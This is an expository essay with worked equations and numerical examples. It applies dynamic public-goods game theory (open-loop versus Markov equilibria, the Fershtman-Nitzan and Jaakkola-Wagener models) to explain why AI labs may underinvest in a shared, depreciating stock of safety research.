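# Dynamic Free-Riding in the Build-Up of AI Safety Knowledge

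## What is a stock of AI safety knowledge, and what does it mean to free-ride on it?

AI safety knowledge is the methods, tools and records that people use to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, the study of how to make a model (the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT) pursue the aims its developers intend. It also includes infrastructure such as tests, monitoring software and systems for reporting accidents. Companies, universities and governments all add to it, and much of what they publish is free for anyone to use. Economists have studied shared resources of this kind for decades, mostly with other examples in mind, and their models usually predict that contributors will supply too little. Some of these models also describe dynamic free-riding, which can occur when contributions last and everyone can see the total.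 A contributor may then also hold back today because others will do less tomorrow if the total is already large.

The stock includes training methods, evaluation software, interpretability tools and incident records. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers published in December 2022, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles. This reduces the need for human labelling, and any developer can read the paper and copy the procedure. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released as open-source software in 2024, is a framework for running evaluations, or standard tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, break the numbers inside a running model into components that a person can sometimes name. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm that AI systems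 have caused or nearly caused.

### Stock, flow and depreciation

These things don't disappear when someone uses them, and they don't have to be remade each year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, therefore treats methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models as a stock. A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath, while a flow is what goes in or out over a period, like the water from the tap. This year's research is a flow that adds to the stock, which goes on making later, stronger models safer.

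The bath also leaks. A sparse autoencoder that someone trained on one model is of little use on the next, though the recipe for training it carries over. Depreciation (δ) is the share of the stock that becomes useless per unit of time. If G is the stock and each of n contributors adds x per year, the stock changes according to

dG/dt = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − δG.

Suppose the contributors together add 10 units a year and a fifth of the stock goes stale each year. The stock then rises to a steady state of 50, where the yearly loss of 10 cancels the yearly addition. If half the stock went stale each year, the same effort would sustain only 20.

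G matters because it lowers danger, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives one formula for this effect. The formula uses a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.) Knowledge multiplies this rate by e^(−G), so each additional unit removes the same proportion of the remaining danger. In Gan's calibration, a lab that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research for a year adds about 1.03 units, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

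These numbers describe a scenario, because Gan chose the yield of safety research so that the model would reproduce a risk judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan's equation for knowledge also leaves out depreciation, which is optimistic for a field where the systems being studied change every few months.

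### Why others can ride for free

A public good benefits everyone, and one party's use of it does not leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Fish in the ocean are not a public good because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A satellite network is not one either, because the operator can refuse service to anyone who does not pay, even though an additional subscriber does not leave less for the others.

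A published training method meets both conditions. An unpublished one, kept in a company's internal code, is more like the satellite network, but other labs still get part of its benefit. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, so a lab that makes its own systems safer also protects its rivals, even if it doesn't share its methods.

To free-ride is to benefit from such a good while leaving others to pay for it, and it requires no bad faith. A company that funds safety work bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies, states and research institutions to invest less when they know they can draw on the investments of others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research has a large upfront cost and that its results spill over to people who did not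 share that cost, which is the usual argument for public research grants. The paper concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research. That is the right strength for the claim, since it rests on what is generally true of basic research and not on a measurement of how much safety research there ought to be.

The idea that AI developers face this kind of problem is several years old. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that customers, courts and regulators give companies in most industries good reason to make safe products, but that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how risky a complex model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and there was little regulation aimed at AI at the time.

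Askell and colleagues then added competition. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can move ahead by cutting safety work to gain speed, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs too. Once all of them have done so, they hold roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They argue that cooperation is more likely when developers trust one another, when the shared gains from cooperating and the shared losses from general defection are large, and when a company risks little by cooperating alone and gains little by defecting when others cooperate.

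The 2019 argument depends on the openly stated assumption that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Sometimes it does not, because a company that arrives late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI turns out to be like that, the pressure to cut corners is weaker. The argument also concerns the care each company takes over its own products during a race, and it doesn't include a shared stock of knowledge that builds up. A contributor to such a stock can have reason to hold back even without a race.

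### The static model

The standard account of how much self-interested contributors provide comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person divides an income between private consumption and a contribution to the public good, and takes everyone else's contribution as given. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes, works through a simple case. Person i has income mᵢ, contributes xᵢ, and enjoys v(mᵢ − xᵢ) from private consumption plus b(G) from the public good, where G is the sum of all contributions. The person goes on giving until

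v′(mᵢ − xᵢ) = b′(G),

that is, until the last pound given costs as much in lost consumption as it brings back to the giver through the public good. Someone for whom even the first pound costs more than it brings back gives nothing, and enjoys G all the same.

Because every unit of G benefits everybody, a planner who wants the largest total benefit adds units until the next one's value, summed over everyone, equals its cost. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a textbook treatment, gives this as the general condition for a public good. Static free-riding arises entirely because each individual counts only their own benefit.

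In an example with three identical AI labs, the next unit of safety knowledge is worth 12 − G to each lab, where G is the existing stock. One more unit costs a lab 3x if it already contributes x, because it assigns its most suitable people first. Costs therefore rise with effort, whereas in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian contributions come out of a fixed income. A lab deciding alone sets 12 − G equal to 3x. Since G is also 3x, each lab contributes 2 and the stock is 6. A planner who counts the benefit to all three labs sets 3 × (12 − G) equal to 3x, so each lab contributes 3 and the stock is 9.

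| | Contributions | Stock | Net benefit to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 48, 48, 48 |
| Planner's solution | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 54, 54, 54 |
| Two labs keep to the plan, one does not | 3, 3, 1.5 | 7.5 | 48.4, 48.4, 58.5 |

All three labs prefer the planner's solution to the outcome in which each decides alone. But each lab has an incentive to contribute less than the plan requires, because at a stock of 9 the last unit it supplies costs it 9 and is worth 3 to it. A lab that expects the others to keep to the plan does best by halving its own contribution, and the bottom row shows its gain from doing so.

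The same reasoning applies to outside help. If a foundation supplies one unit of safety knowledge, each lab cuts its contribution from 2 units to about 1.83, so the stock rises by only half a unit. In the income version of the model, if a government taxes the contributors to pay for the public good, they reduce their own gifts by exactly the amount of the tax and the total doesn't change, as long as all of them still give something.

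Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the related neutrality result, in which moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged because the recipient gives more by exactly as much as the other gives less. The result assumes that a pound buys the same amount of the public good whoever spends it. Few people would say that of research, so the result does not show that shifting money between two labs that both already contribute does nothing for safety.

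At least one model applies this static frame to AI. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, each manager can cause a bad outcome for everyone, so the safety that one buys benefits them all. Each relies on the others' purchases, and they end up with less safety than they would choose together.

### From one decision to many

In the three-lab example, everyone acts only once. Real contributions last, which changes their value. Suppose one more unit of knowledge is worth 6 a year to a lab, a fifth of it goes stale each year, and the lab discounts the future at 5% a year. Over its lifetime, the unit is then worth 6 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 24 to the lab, provided that nobody else changes what they do in response.

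But the others may well see from the published papers how large the stock has become and decide to do a little less work next year. Their reduced effort would then offset part of the added unit, and the lab that added it would get back less than 24. This fall in others' future contributions is called dynamic crowding-out. Whether it happens depends on how contributors make their plans, and game theorists distinguish two main kinds of plan.

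An open-loop strategy is a plan fixed at the start for all later dates, whatever happens to the stock. Someone who sets up a standing order of £20 a month to the village library for ten years, and never checks how many books it has, is following one. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (2013) defends using such strategies when contributors cannot observe one another's investments.

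A Markov strategy is a rule that sets a player's contribution based only on the current size of the stock. For example, a flatmate might buy washing-up liquid whenever the bottle is less than a quarter full, no matter who emptied it or who bought the last one. If you top up the bottle yourself, you mostly postpone their next purchase, and knowing this gives you a reason to leave the bottle alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use Markov strategies to model two AI firms, each of which sets its speed of development based only on both firms' current capabilities and the current state of safety. The players' strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium when no player can gain by switching to another strategy, whatever the current state.

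The open-loop equilibrium is the static benchmark for a stock that lasts, because each contributor still treats the others' contributions as fixed. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), a study of rival firms that build up capacity, shows how this simplifies the decision. A firm that takes its rival's whole investment path as given can decide on its next unit as if nobody would ever invest again, but it can't do so if its rival reacts to the stock.

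In the example, the planner wants a stock of 9 and the static benchmark delivers 6. The question for AI safety is whether contributors who can watch a cumulative stock and respond to it end up below that benchmark, and if so by how much. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, found that they do in a model in which contributors free-ride on future contributions as well as current ones. This result is not general. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (2025) reports a later finding by the economist Franz Wirl that more complicated rules can leave contributors better off than the open-loop equilibrium does.

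Nobody appears to have applied a game of the Fershtman–Nitzan type directly to AI safety, though a limited search could miss a working paper. Several models of AI development come close. In Gan's racing model, labs share a hazard and accumulate safety knowledge, but each lab's safety effort is fixed and the labs choose only how fast to go. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lets safety effort vary, but a single regulator sets it for a single lab, so free-riding cannot arise. Fudenberg and Koh model the strategic half of the problem, with two firms that watch the state of the world and react to it, but safety advances at a constant rate whatever the firms do.

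## How can expected future contributions reduce contributions today?

Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* shows that contributions can fall below the static benchmark, using a game simple enough to solve by hand. Several contributors add to a common stock over an unlimited future, and each enjoys whatever the stock yields at every moment. The algebra shows which assumptions cause the loss and how large it is when they hold.

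### The game

There are n identical contributors, such as AI labs. Contributor i adds xᵢ a year. As before, the stock G grows by the sum of these contributions minus depreciation δG.

Each year contributor i receives the payoff

aG − (b/2)G² − (c/2)xᵢ²

and discounts future payoffs at a rate r. The terms with G are the benefit from the stock. Call this benefit f(G). One more unit of stock adds f′(G) = a − bG a year to each contributor's benefit, so the earliest units are worth about a, and the value of further units falls steadily until it reaches zero at G = a/b. The parameter b measures how quickly the contributors become satisfied. If b is zero, the thousandth safety paper is as useful as the first.

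The last term is the cost of contributing. For a contributor that already gives x, the next unit costs cx, so doing two years' work in one year costs more than spreading it out. If the marginal cost did not rise, contributors would jump to their preferred stock at once, and there would be little to study about timing.

Economists call this a linear-quadratic game because the stock changes in proportion to contributions and the payoffs contain squares. They use it often because the best rules can be straight lines. It leaves out a great deal, including secrecy, commercial rivalry, and doubt about what the stock is worth.

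### The planner and the open-loop equilibrium

If the stock has reached a steady state, the lifetime value of one more unit to a contributor is f′(G)/(r + δ). The earlier example used the same calculation to turn a benefit of 6 a year into 24.

A planner counts that value once for each of the n contributors and asks them to give until the cost of the next unit catches up:

cx = n(a − bG)/(r + δ).

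In a steady state the contributions exactly replace depreciation, so nx = δG and each contributor gives x = δG/n. Putting this into the planner's condition and solving for G gives

G(planner) = a / [b + cδ(r + δ)/n²].

In the open-loop equilibrium each contributor takes the others' plans as fixed and counts only its own benefit. The condition loses its n and becomes cx = (a − bG)/(r + δ), which leads to

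G(open-loop) = a / [b + cδ(r + δ)/n].

The formulas differ only in whether they contain n² or n. In each, the larger the term added to b, the further the stock stays below a/b, the level at which an extra unit has no value. When n = 1, both formulas give a / [b + cδ(r + δ)], the stock a single contributor would build. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) solves a family of two-player games that includes Fershtman and Nitzan's, and its steady states reduce to these two formulas when n = 2.

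The open-loop equilibrium serves as the static benchmark, and it comes very close to the outcome of a game in which everyone acts only once. *A dynamic conjectural variations model in the private provision of public goods* (Itaya and Shimomura, 2001) compares the dynamic game with its static counterpart. *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy* (Marsiliani and Renström) reports their finding that the open-loop steady state satisfies almost the same condition as the static game in which each person takes the others' gifts as given.

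In the linear-quadratic game, the open-loop equilibrium differs from the static one only because of discounting. A contributor who chose a constant yearly contribution and cared only about its yearly payoff once the stock had settled would give until cx = f′(G)/δ, since another unit a year would eventually raise the stock by 1/δ units. The open-loop condition has r + δ in place of δ, because the contributor gives now and benefits later. With no discounting, the two conditions are identical. Figuières cites several other dynamic games in which the match becomes exact in a limiting case, so he treats the open-loop equilibrium as an approximation to static behaviour.

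### What changes when everyone watches the stock

Labs can read the journals, so they have little reason to stick to an open-loop plan if the stock of safety knowledge turns out to be twice as large as expected. Suppose instead that all labs use Markov strategies and each knows the others do.

To find the Markov equilibrium, let V(G) be the total discounted payoff that a contributor can expect from now on if the current stock is G. If every other contributor follows the rule φ(G), then V must satisfy

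rV(G) = max over x of { f(G) − (c/2)x² + V′(G)[x + (n − 1)φ(G) − δG] }.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard tool for such problems. It works like a rule for pricing an asset. The left side is the yearly return required on an asset worth V at interest rate r. The right side is the asset's actual return, which is this year's payoff plus the change in V as the stock of knowledge grows or shrinks. Huang (2019), in *Applications of the differential game framework with the linear-quadratic form*, prefers this equation to the main alternative, Pontryagin's maximum principle, because it gives a sufficient condition for the best plan, while the maximum principle gives only a necessary one.

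The solution then takes four steps.

1. Find the best contribution. One more unit costs cx and adds V′(G) to the future, so the contributor gives until cx = V′(G). All contributors are alike, so they share the rule φ(G) = V′(G)/c.

2. Put that rule back into the equation. The maximisation disappears and leaves

   rV = aG − (b/2)G² + [(2n − 1)/(2c)](V′)² − δG·V′.

3. Guess the shape of V. Since the payoffs are quadratic, try V(G) = C + BG − (E/2)G², which means V′(G) = B − EG.

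4. Match coefficients. The equation has to hold at every value of G, so the terms in G² must balance separately from the terms in G and from the constants. This produces one equation for each unknown:

   (2n − 1)E²/c + (r + 2δ)E = b

   B = a / [r + δ + (2n − 1)E/c]

   C = (2n − 1)B²/(2cr).

The equation for E has a positive and a negative root. Only the positive root is relevant, because with the negative root contributions would rise so steeply with the stock that any small departure from the steady state would grow without limit. The equilibrium rule is therefore a falling straight line, φ(G) = (B − EG)/c. For each extra unit in the stock, every contributor gives E/c less per year.

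Setting the total contribution nφ(G) equal to the depreciation δG gives G = nB/(cδ + nE). After substituting for B and using the equation for E to bring b back in, this becomes

G(Markov) = a / [b + cδ(r + δ)/n + δE(n − 1)/n].

The formula is the open-loop one with an additional term in the denominator. If there are at least two contributors, some depreciation, and a positive E, the stock settles lower than in the open-loop equilibrium.

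Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, analysed the reverse of this game, in which two countries emit pollution into a shared stock and each wants to emit while the other holds back. Their slope parameter satisfies the same quadratic equation as E does for two contributors, with the damage from pollution in place of b. If one country cuts its emissions sharply, the pollution stock falls. The other country's emissions then do less damage at the margin, so it emits more. Each country foresees this response, and in the long run both have more pollution than they would under an agreement.

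The neighbour emits more because that has become its best choice, and neither country is threatening or punishing the other. Similarly, a lab that finds most of its safety problems already solved has good reason to move its researchers to other work.

### Three contributors in numbers

The following example is the author's own, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Let a = 10, b = 0.1, c = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, with three contributors. An extra unit of stock is worthless once the stock reaches a/b = 100. The equation for E becomes 5E² + 0.5E = 0.1, whose positive root is exactly 0.1, and B comes to 12.5. Each contributor therefore follows the rule

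φ(G) = 12.5 − 0.1G.

| | Steady-state stock | Yearly contribution of each | Discounted payoff of each, starting from an empty stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 93.75 | 6.25 | 4,233 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 83.3 | 5.56 | 4,082 |
| Markov equilibrium | 75 | 5 | 3,906 |
| One contributor alone | 62.5 | 12.5 | 2,435 |

The open-loop stock is 10.4 units below the planner's, and the Markov stock is 18.75 units below it. The shortfall is thus 1.8 times what the static benchmark would lead one to expect. Measured in payoffs it is about 2.2 times as large, partly because the contributors also hold back while the stock is still small. At an empty stock each of them gives 12.5 a year in the Markov equilibrium, against about 15.3 in the open-loop one and 29.1 under the planner. (The open-loop equilibrium itself lies a little below the static game without discounting, which would give 88.2.)

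To see where the 1.8 comes from, consider one contributor at the Markov steady state. The stock is 75, so another unit is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 a year to that contributor. If nobody reacted, the unit would have a lifetime value of 2.5/0.3 = 8.33. But the other two contributors each cut their yearly effort by 0.1 for every extra unit they see. Together they erode the added unit at a rate of 0.2 a year, on top of the 0.2 from depreciation, so about 67% of it is left after one year, compared with 82% under depreciation alone. Its lifetime value to the contributor is therefore 2.5/0.5 = 5, which equals the marginal cost of contributing. Someone who expected no reaction would value the unit at 8.33 and contribute more.

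The size of the effect depends on the number of contributors, n. Changing only n gives the following stocks.

| Contributors | Planner | Open-loop | Markov | Markov shortfall as a multiple of the open-loop shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 83.3 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 99.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 2.7 |

As the number of contributors rises from two to ten, each one reacts less to an extra unit (E falls from about 0.12 to 0.06), but the combined response of everyone else rises from about 0.12 units a year to about 0.55 because there are more of them. Both shortfalls are slightly larger with three contributors than with two, but they are smaller with ten, because many small efforts cost less in total than a few large ones. From three contributors to ten, the open-loop shortfall halves, from 10.4 units to 5.1, while the Markov shortfall falls only from 18.75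 to 13.9. The static model is therefore a worse guide to the size of the problem when there are many contributors.

A bigger group does not always build a bigger stock. Marsiliani and Renström study people who can also save, so their incomes depend on their past choices. They find that total provision in the open-loop equilibrium rises with population whenever people want more of the public good as they get richer. This can fail in the equilibrium where people respond to one another's wealth. In an example they construct, provision grows with population up to a certain size and then shrinks, because each additional person who might make up the shortfall strengthens the strategic incentive to hold back.

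### The slope of other people's rules

The straight-line rule made the game solvable, but the logic does not depend on it. Suppose the other contributors follow any smooth rule φ, straight or curved. Differentiate the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with respect to G. Since x is already at its best value, a tiny change in x makes no difference to the payoff, and the terms that involve it drop out. (Huang credits Itaya and Shimomura with introducing this shortcut, which uses what economists call the envelope theorem, as a simpler way to study such games.) What remains is

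rV′(G) = f′(G) + V″(G)·(dG/dt) + V′(G)[(n − 1)φ′(G) − δ].

In a steady state dG/dt is zero, and V′(G) equals cx because each contributor gives until the cost of the next unit matches its value. Rearranging gives the condition that any steady state of this kind must satisfy:

**cx[r + δ − (n − 1)φ′(G)] = f′(G).**

Here φ′(G) is the slope of each other contributor's rule, the change in that contributor's yearly contribution when the stock is one unit larger. In the example, φ′ is −0.1, and the condition holds because 5 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5 = f′(75).

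If φ′ is zero, the others do not react, and the condition is the same as the open-loop one. If φ′ is negative, the term −(n − 1)φ′ is positive and adds to δ in the brackets. A contributor who knows that others will cut back as the stock grows therefore behaves as if the stock wore out faster than it does. If φ′ is positive, the term is negative, and additions to the stock seem to last longer because they draw in contributions from others. The sign of φ′ near the steady state therefore determines whether watching the stock makes free-riding worse or better.

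Dockner and Nishimura derive the same condition in *Private Investment of a Public Project*, using a model with yearly steps in which each unit contributed costs one unit. Their version has 1 in place of cx, so a contributor's marginal benefit plus the sum of the others' slopes must equal the interest rate plus the depreciation rate. This agreement suggests that the result does not depend on continuous time or quadratic costs.

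Figuières calls decisions Markov substitutes when each player invests less as the rival's stock grows, and Markov complements when each invests more. For his family of two-player games, he proves that one can tell which case applies from the payoffs, without solving for the equilibrium. He also proves that long-run competition is harsher than in the open-loop equilibrium under substitutes and milder under complements. This helped make sense of conflicting earlier results. Models of companies building up production capacity had shown harsher competition when the companies respond to each other's stocks, while models of arms races and advertising had shown milder competition.

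Itaya and Shimomura offer another interpretation of the slope that connects it to static models. Some economists who study one-shot giving assume that each donor has a belief, called a conjectural variation, about how the others would respond if the donor gave one more pound. In the standard static model this belief is zero, since everyone takes the others' gifts as given. Critics found other values arbitrary, because nobody has time to respond in a one-shot game. Itaya and Shimomura derive the belief from the dynamic game, where people do have time to respond, and show that whether it is zero depends on the kind of strategy the players use.

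In the numerical example, the reaction of the other two contributors lowers the lifetime value of a unit by 40%, from 8.33 to 5. Each contributor therefore behaves like a static donor who expects the others to withdraw 0.4 units for every unit it gives. A static model would reproduce the Markov steady state if it included this belief, but not if it made the usual assumption that the others don't react.

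The same distinction affects policy. In *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady‐State Subsidies*, Yanase (2006) found that the subsidy that restores efficiency follows a simple rule if contributors use open-loop strategies but a complicated one if they use Markov strategies.

### When extra knowledge never loses value

In the linear-quadratic game, contributors give less as the stock grows because each further unit is worth less to them. Setting b = 0 removes this feature, so each unit brings every contributor a benefit of a per year whatever the size of the stock. The equation for E becomes (2n − 1)E²/c + (r + 2δ)E = 0. Its negative root is again unstable, and the other root is zero. With E = 0, contributions don't depend on the stock, and each contributor gives a/[c(r + δ)] per year forever.

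With the other numbers unchanged, each contributor provides 33.3 units, and the stock settles at 500 in both the open-loop and the Markov equilibrium. A planner would choose a stock of 1,500. Ordinary free-riding is just as severe, since each contributor still ignores the benefit to the other two, but observing the stock causes no additional loss.

The extra free-riding therefore depends on diminishing returns, which are a natural assumption for knowledge that reduces danger. In Gan's hazard formula, for instance, each unit of knowledge removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so a unit removes less risk in absolute terms when the stock is already large. If each discovery instead made the next one more useful, a contributor would have no reason to expect others to slow down as the stock grows.

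### Three contributors can build less than one

Diminishing returns can also be strong enough to produce a stranger result. Comparing the Markov formula with the formula for one contributor alone shows that the group ends up with the smaller stock whenever

E > c(r + δ).

Since the slope of the rule is −E/c, this means that each contributor cuts its yearly effort by more than r + δ for every extra unit of stock. Unlike a lone contributor, a group can split the work to keep each member's costs low, but each member also expects the others to make up for whatever it leaves undone. This disadvantage outweighs the advantage of splitting the work when the reactions are steeper than r + δ.

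The original example is not of this kind, because E is 0.1, which is less than c(r + δ) at 0.3. But suppose the cost of contributing falls tenfold, to c = 0.1. With three contributors, E is then 0.04, which is more than c(r + δ) at 0.03. One contributor alone would maintain a stock of 94.3, but three would maintain only 93.2. Two would maintain even less, 92.6, and ten would maintain 95.7.

The gap between one contributor and three is small, and the three are better off because each pays only a third of the cost, so the example does not imply that a field should have a single safety lab. It does show that cheaper safety work reduces the static shortfall much faster than the Markov shortfall. With three contributors, the planner's stock is 99.3 and the open-loop stock is 98.0, a static shortfall of 1.3 units. The Markov shortfall is 6.2 units, almost five times as large, compared with 1.8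 times in the original example. The static benchmark alone would therefore make it look as if cheap contributions had nearly solved the problem.

This happens because a contributor that can easily produce safety research can also easily adjust its effort. It can leave a gap open today and close it later if nobody else does, and all the others can reason the same way.

### When the stock never wears out

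When δ is zero, the terms after b in the steady-state formulas vanish, and every formula gives a/b. None of the stock needs replacing, so the contributors keep adding to it as long as another unit has any value. In the example, the planner, the open-loop contributors and the Markov contributors all end with a stock of 100, and so would one contributor alone.

They do not get there at the same speed. In each case the remaining gap, 100 − G, closes at a constant proportional rate k, which solves one of these equations:

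- planner: k² + rk = n²b/c
- open-loop: k² + rk = nb/c
- Markov: (2 − 1/n)k² + rk = nb/c

In the example, the yearly rates are 0.9 for the planner, 0.5 for the open-loop contributors and about 0.4 for the Markov contributors. Starting from nothing, the planner would have 83 units after two years, the open-loop contributors 63 and the Markov contributors 55. The planner would reach 90 units after 2.6 years, the open-loop contributors after 4.6 and the Markov contributors after 5.8.

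When knowledge lasts forever, dynamic free-riding delays the build-up of the stock but does not reduce its final size. In this game, delaying a unit forfeits only the benefits it would have brought earlier, and the Markov contributors lose about 3.5% of the planner's discounted payoff, compared with 7.7% when a fifth of the stock wears out each year. A year of delay could do much more harm if a catastrophe could happen before the stock is complete, a risk the game does not include.

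Depreciation turns a delay in contributions into a permanent shortfall. When part of the stock of knowledge becomes outdated every year, contributors have to keep replacing it, and each can keep leaving some of that work to the others.

### How far the result reaches

Other economists have tested whether the ranking holds when parts of the model change. Fujiwara and Matsueda (2009), in *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods: A Generalization*, replaced the linear production function with a more flexible constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and the cooperative, open-loop and Markov steady states kept their order. *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods with uncertainty* adds random shocks to the stock of the public good. If the size of the shocks depends on the current stock, contributors use the same type of rule as they do under certainty.

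In Marsiliani and Renström's model, this ranking holds when people spend more on both private consumption and the public good as they become richer. It reverses if they instead spend less on private consumption, and the stock is then larger in the equilibrium where they react to one another. This is unlikely for a household's whole budget, since few people respond to a pay rise by spending less on themselves, but it confirms that the effect depends on which way others adjust.

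The most important restriction is that Fershtman and Nitzan solved for a straight-line rule, which economists have concentrated on largely because it is easy to compute. The same game has other Markov equilibria, in which the contributors' rules are curved or broken lines, and these can produce better outcomes. For the pollution version of the game, *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) traces the poor performance of the straight-line equilibrium to the mechanism described above, in which each country emits more today because it knows that the others will emit less once the stock of carbon is larger. The paper also finds equilibria in which this incentive is much weaker.

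## Can the same dynamics produce more contributions instead of fewer?

In theory they can. The shortfall in Fershtman and Nitzan's game arises because everyone expects the others to give less as the stock grows. With the same payoffs and information, they could instead expect the others to give more, and that expectation could also turn out to be correct.

### One game, many equilibria

The slope condition from the previous section applies only in a steady state. To describe a rule at every level of the stock, replace V′ with cφ in the differentiated Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which gives

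φ′(G) = [(r + δ)φ − f′(G)/c] / [(2n − 1)φ − δG].

This equation determines the rule's slope at each point but not its starting level, so a family of curves satisfies it, including Fershtman and Nitzan's downward-sloping line.

In the earlier example, that line takes three contributors to a stock of 75. Other curves lead them to other steady states. The curve that settles at 83.3 is flat at that point, so the long-run stock is the same as in the open-loop equilibrium. Curves that settle between 83.3 and 90 slope upwards there, so each contributor gives slightly more when the stock is slightly larger. Above 90 the stock cannot settle because the slope is too steep. For each extra unit of stock, the three contributors would together add more than the 0.2 units a year lost to depreciation, so any small rise in the stock would keep growing.

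At a stock of 90, each contributor responds to an extra unit by giving 0.067 more a year. Together they give 0.2 more, which exactly replaces what the unit loses to depreciation. A contributor who adds a unit therefore pays only a third of its upkeep. The steady-state condition becomes cx(r + δ/n) = f′(G), and solving it gives

G(best) = a / [b + cδ(nr + δ)/n²].

The planner's formula has r where this one has nr. Contributors in this equilibrium share the cost of replacing old knowledge, but each still bears the full delay before the benefits arrive. If they discount the future at 1% a year instead of 10%, the delay matters little and the gap almost closes, with a stock of 95.1 compared with the planner's 95.5.

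Franz Wirl explored these curved rules in a 1996 article, *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, which has the same main title as Fershtman and Nitzan's paper. In *The Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012) credit him with observing that the linear equilibrium gives the lowest welfare of the available equilibria. They add that he did not solve for the strategies explicitly, which makes it hard to draw clear conclusions about the steady states. Using linear rules also spares economists from choosing among equilibria. For example, *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) proves for a climate game that, under certain conditions, at most one Markov perfect equilibrium has linear rules.

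### Rules that jump

Most of the curved rules work near their own steady state but not at every possible stock. For instance, the curve that settles at 85 gets steeper as the stock rises. Above about 95, contributors following it would keep adding more than wears out, even though further units are almost worthless. Without a sensible plan for such stocks, nobody can work out what a deviation would lead to, so nobody can check that the rule is an equilibrium.

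Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, solved the problem by letting contribution rules jump, so that a contributor may give a lot just below some level of the stock and much less just above it. If the stock rises from below that level and falls from above it, it has no ordinary path once it reaches that level. Jaakkola and Wagener treat it as staying there and calculate payoffs from the share of time it would spend on either side. They then show that players never end up in this position in equilibrium.

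Their main example is a game in which countries emit carbon into a shared atmosphere. Exactly one equilibrium of this game has rules without jumps, and most earlier papers studied that one. Jaakkola and Wagener prove that every other symmetric equilibrium in which the players' expected payoff changes smoothly with the stock is at least as good from every starting point. Many of these equilibria are strictly better.

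The 2026 version of their work adds the qualification that equilibria with a threshold at which expected payoffs drop suddenly can be worse than the linear equilibrium when the stock of carbon is already high. If many small countries all emit heavily, no single country can stop the stock from rising by cutting its own emissions to zero, so each does best to emit heavily too.

These results matter for contributions because the pollution game is the contribution game with its variables redefined. The pollution stock corresponds to how far the contribution stock falls short of a/b, the level at which another unit is worthless, and an emission corresponds to a contribution withheld. The payoffs and the growth of the stock then match term by term, except that Jaakkola and Wagener limit each country's yearly emissions.

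In their best equilibria, countries emit until carbon reaches a target level and then cut emissions sharply to hold it there. If the stock falls below the target, everyone emits more until it returns. If one country overshoots, the others increase their own emissions a little instead of cutting them to compensate, and the world drifts towards a much more polluted steady state. Each country stays at the target to avoid that drift.

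This resembles a trigger strategy, in which players cooperate until someone defects and then punish the defector. Here, however, countries need only watch the carbon stock, without finding out who caused a rise. Carrying out the punishment is also in each country's own interest, because emitting more is its best response once the stock is above the target. In a calibration with five major powers and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best equilibrium closes 50% to 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation.

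### Starting from the wrong side

That calibration starts with half the efficient stock of carbon in the atmosphere, so the countries only have to keep the stock from rising past its target. A public good built from nothing starts far below its target, which corresponds to an atmosphere that is already badly polluted. This difference greatly affects what the better equilibria can achieve.

With three contributors, a trigger-like rule can hold the stock at the planner's level of 93.75 if it is already there. The rule cannot raise a smaller stock to that level, because it lets the stock fall whenever it is below 93.75. The highest steady state that contributors can reach from an empty stock is 90. The table compares it with the outcomes from the previous section. The calculation is the author's own and puts no limit on yearly contributions.

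| | Long-run stock | Years to reach a stock of 75 | Discounted payoff of each, starting from an empty stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 93.75 | 1.7 | 4,233 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 83.3 | 4.2 | 4,082 |
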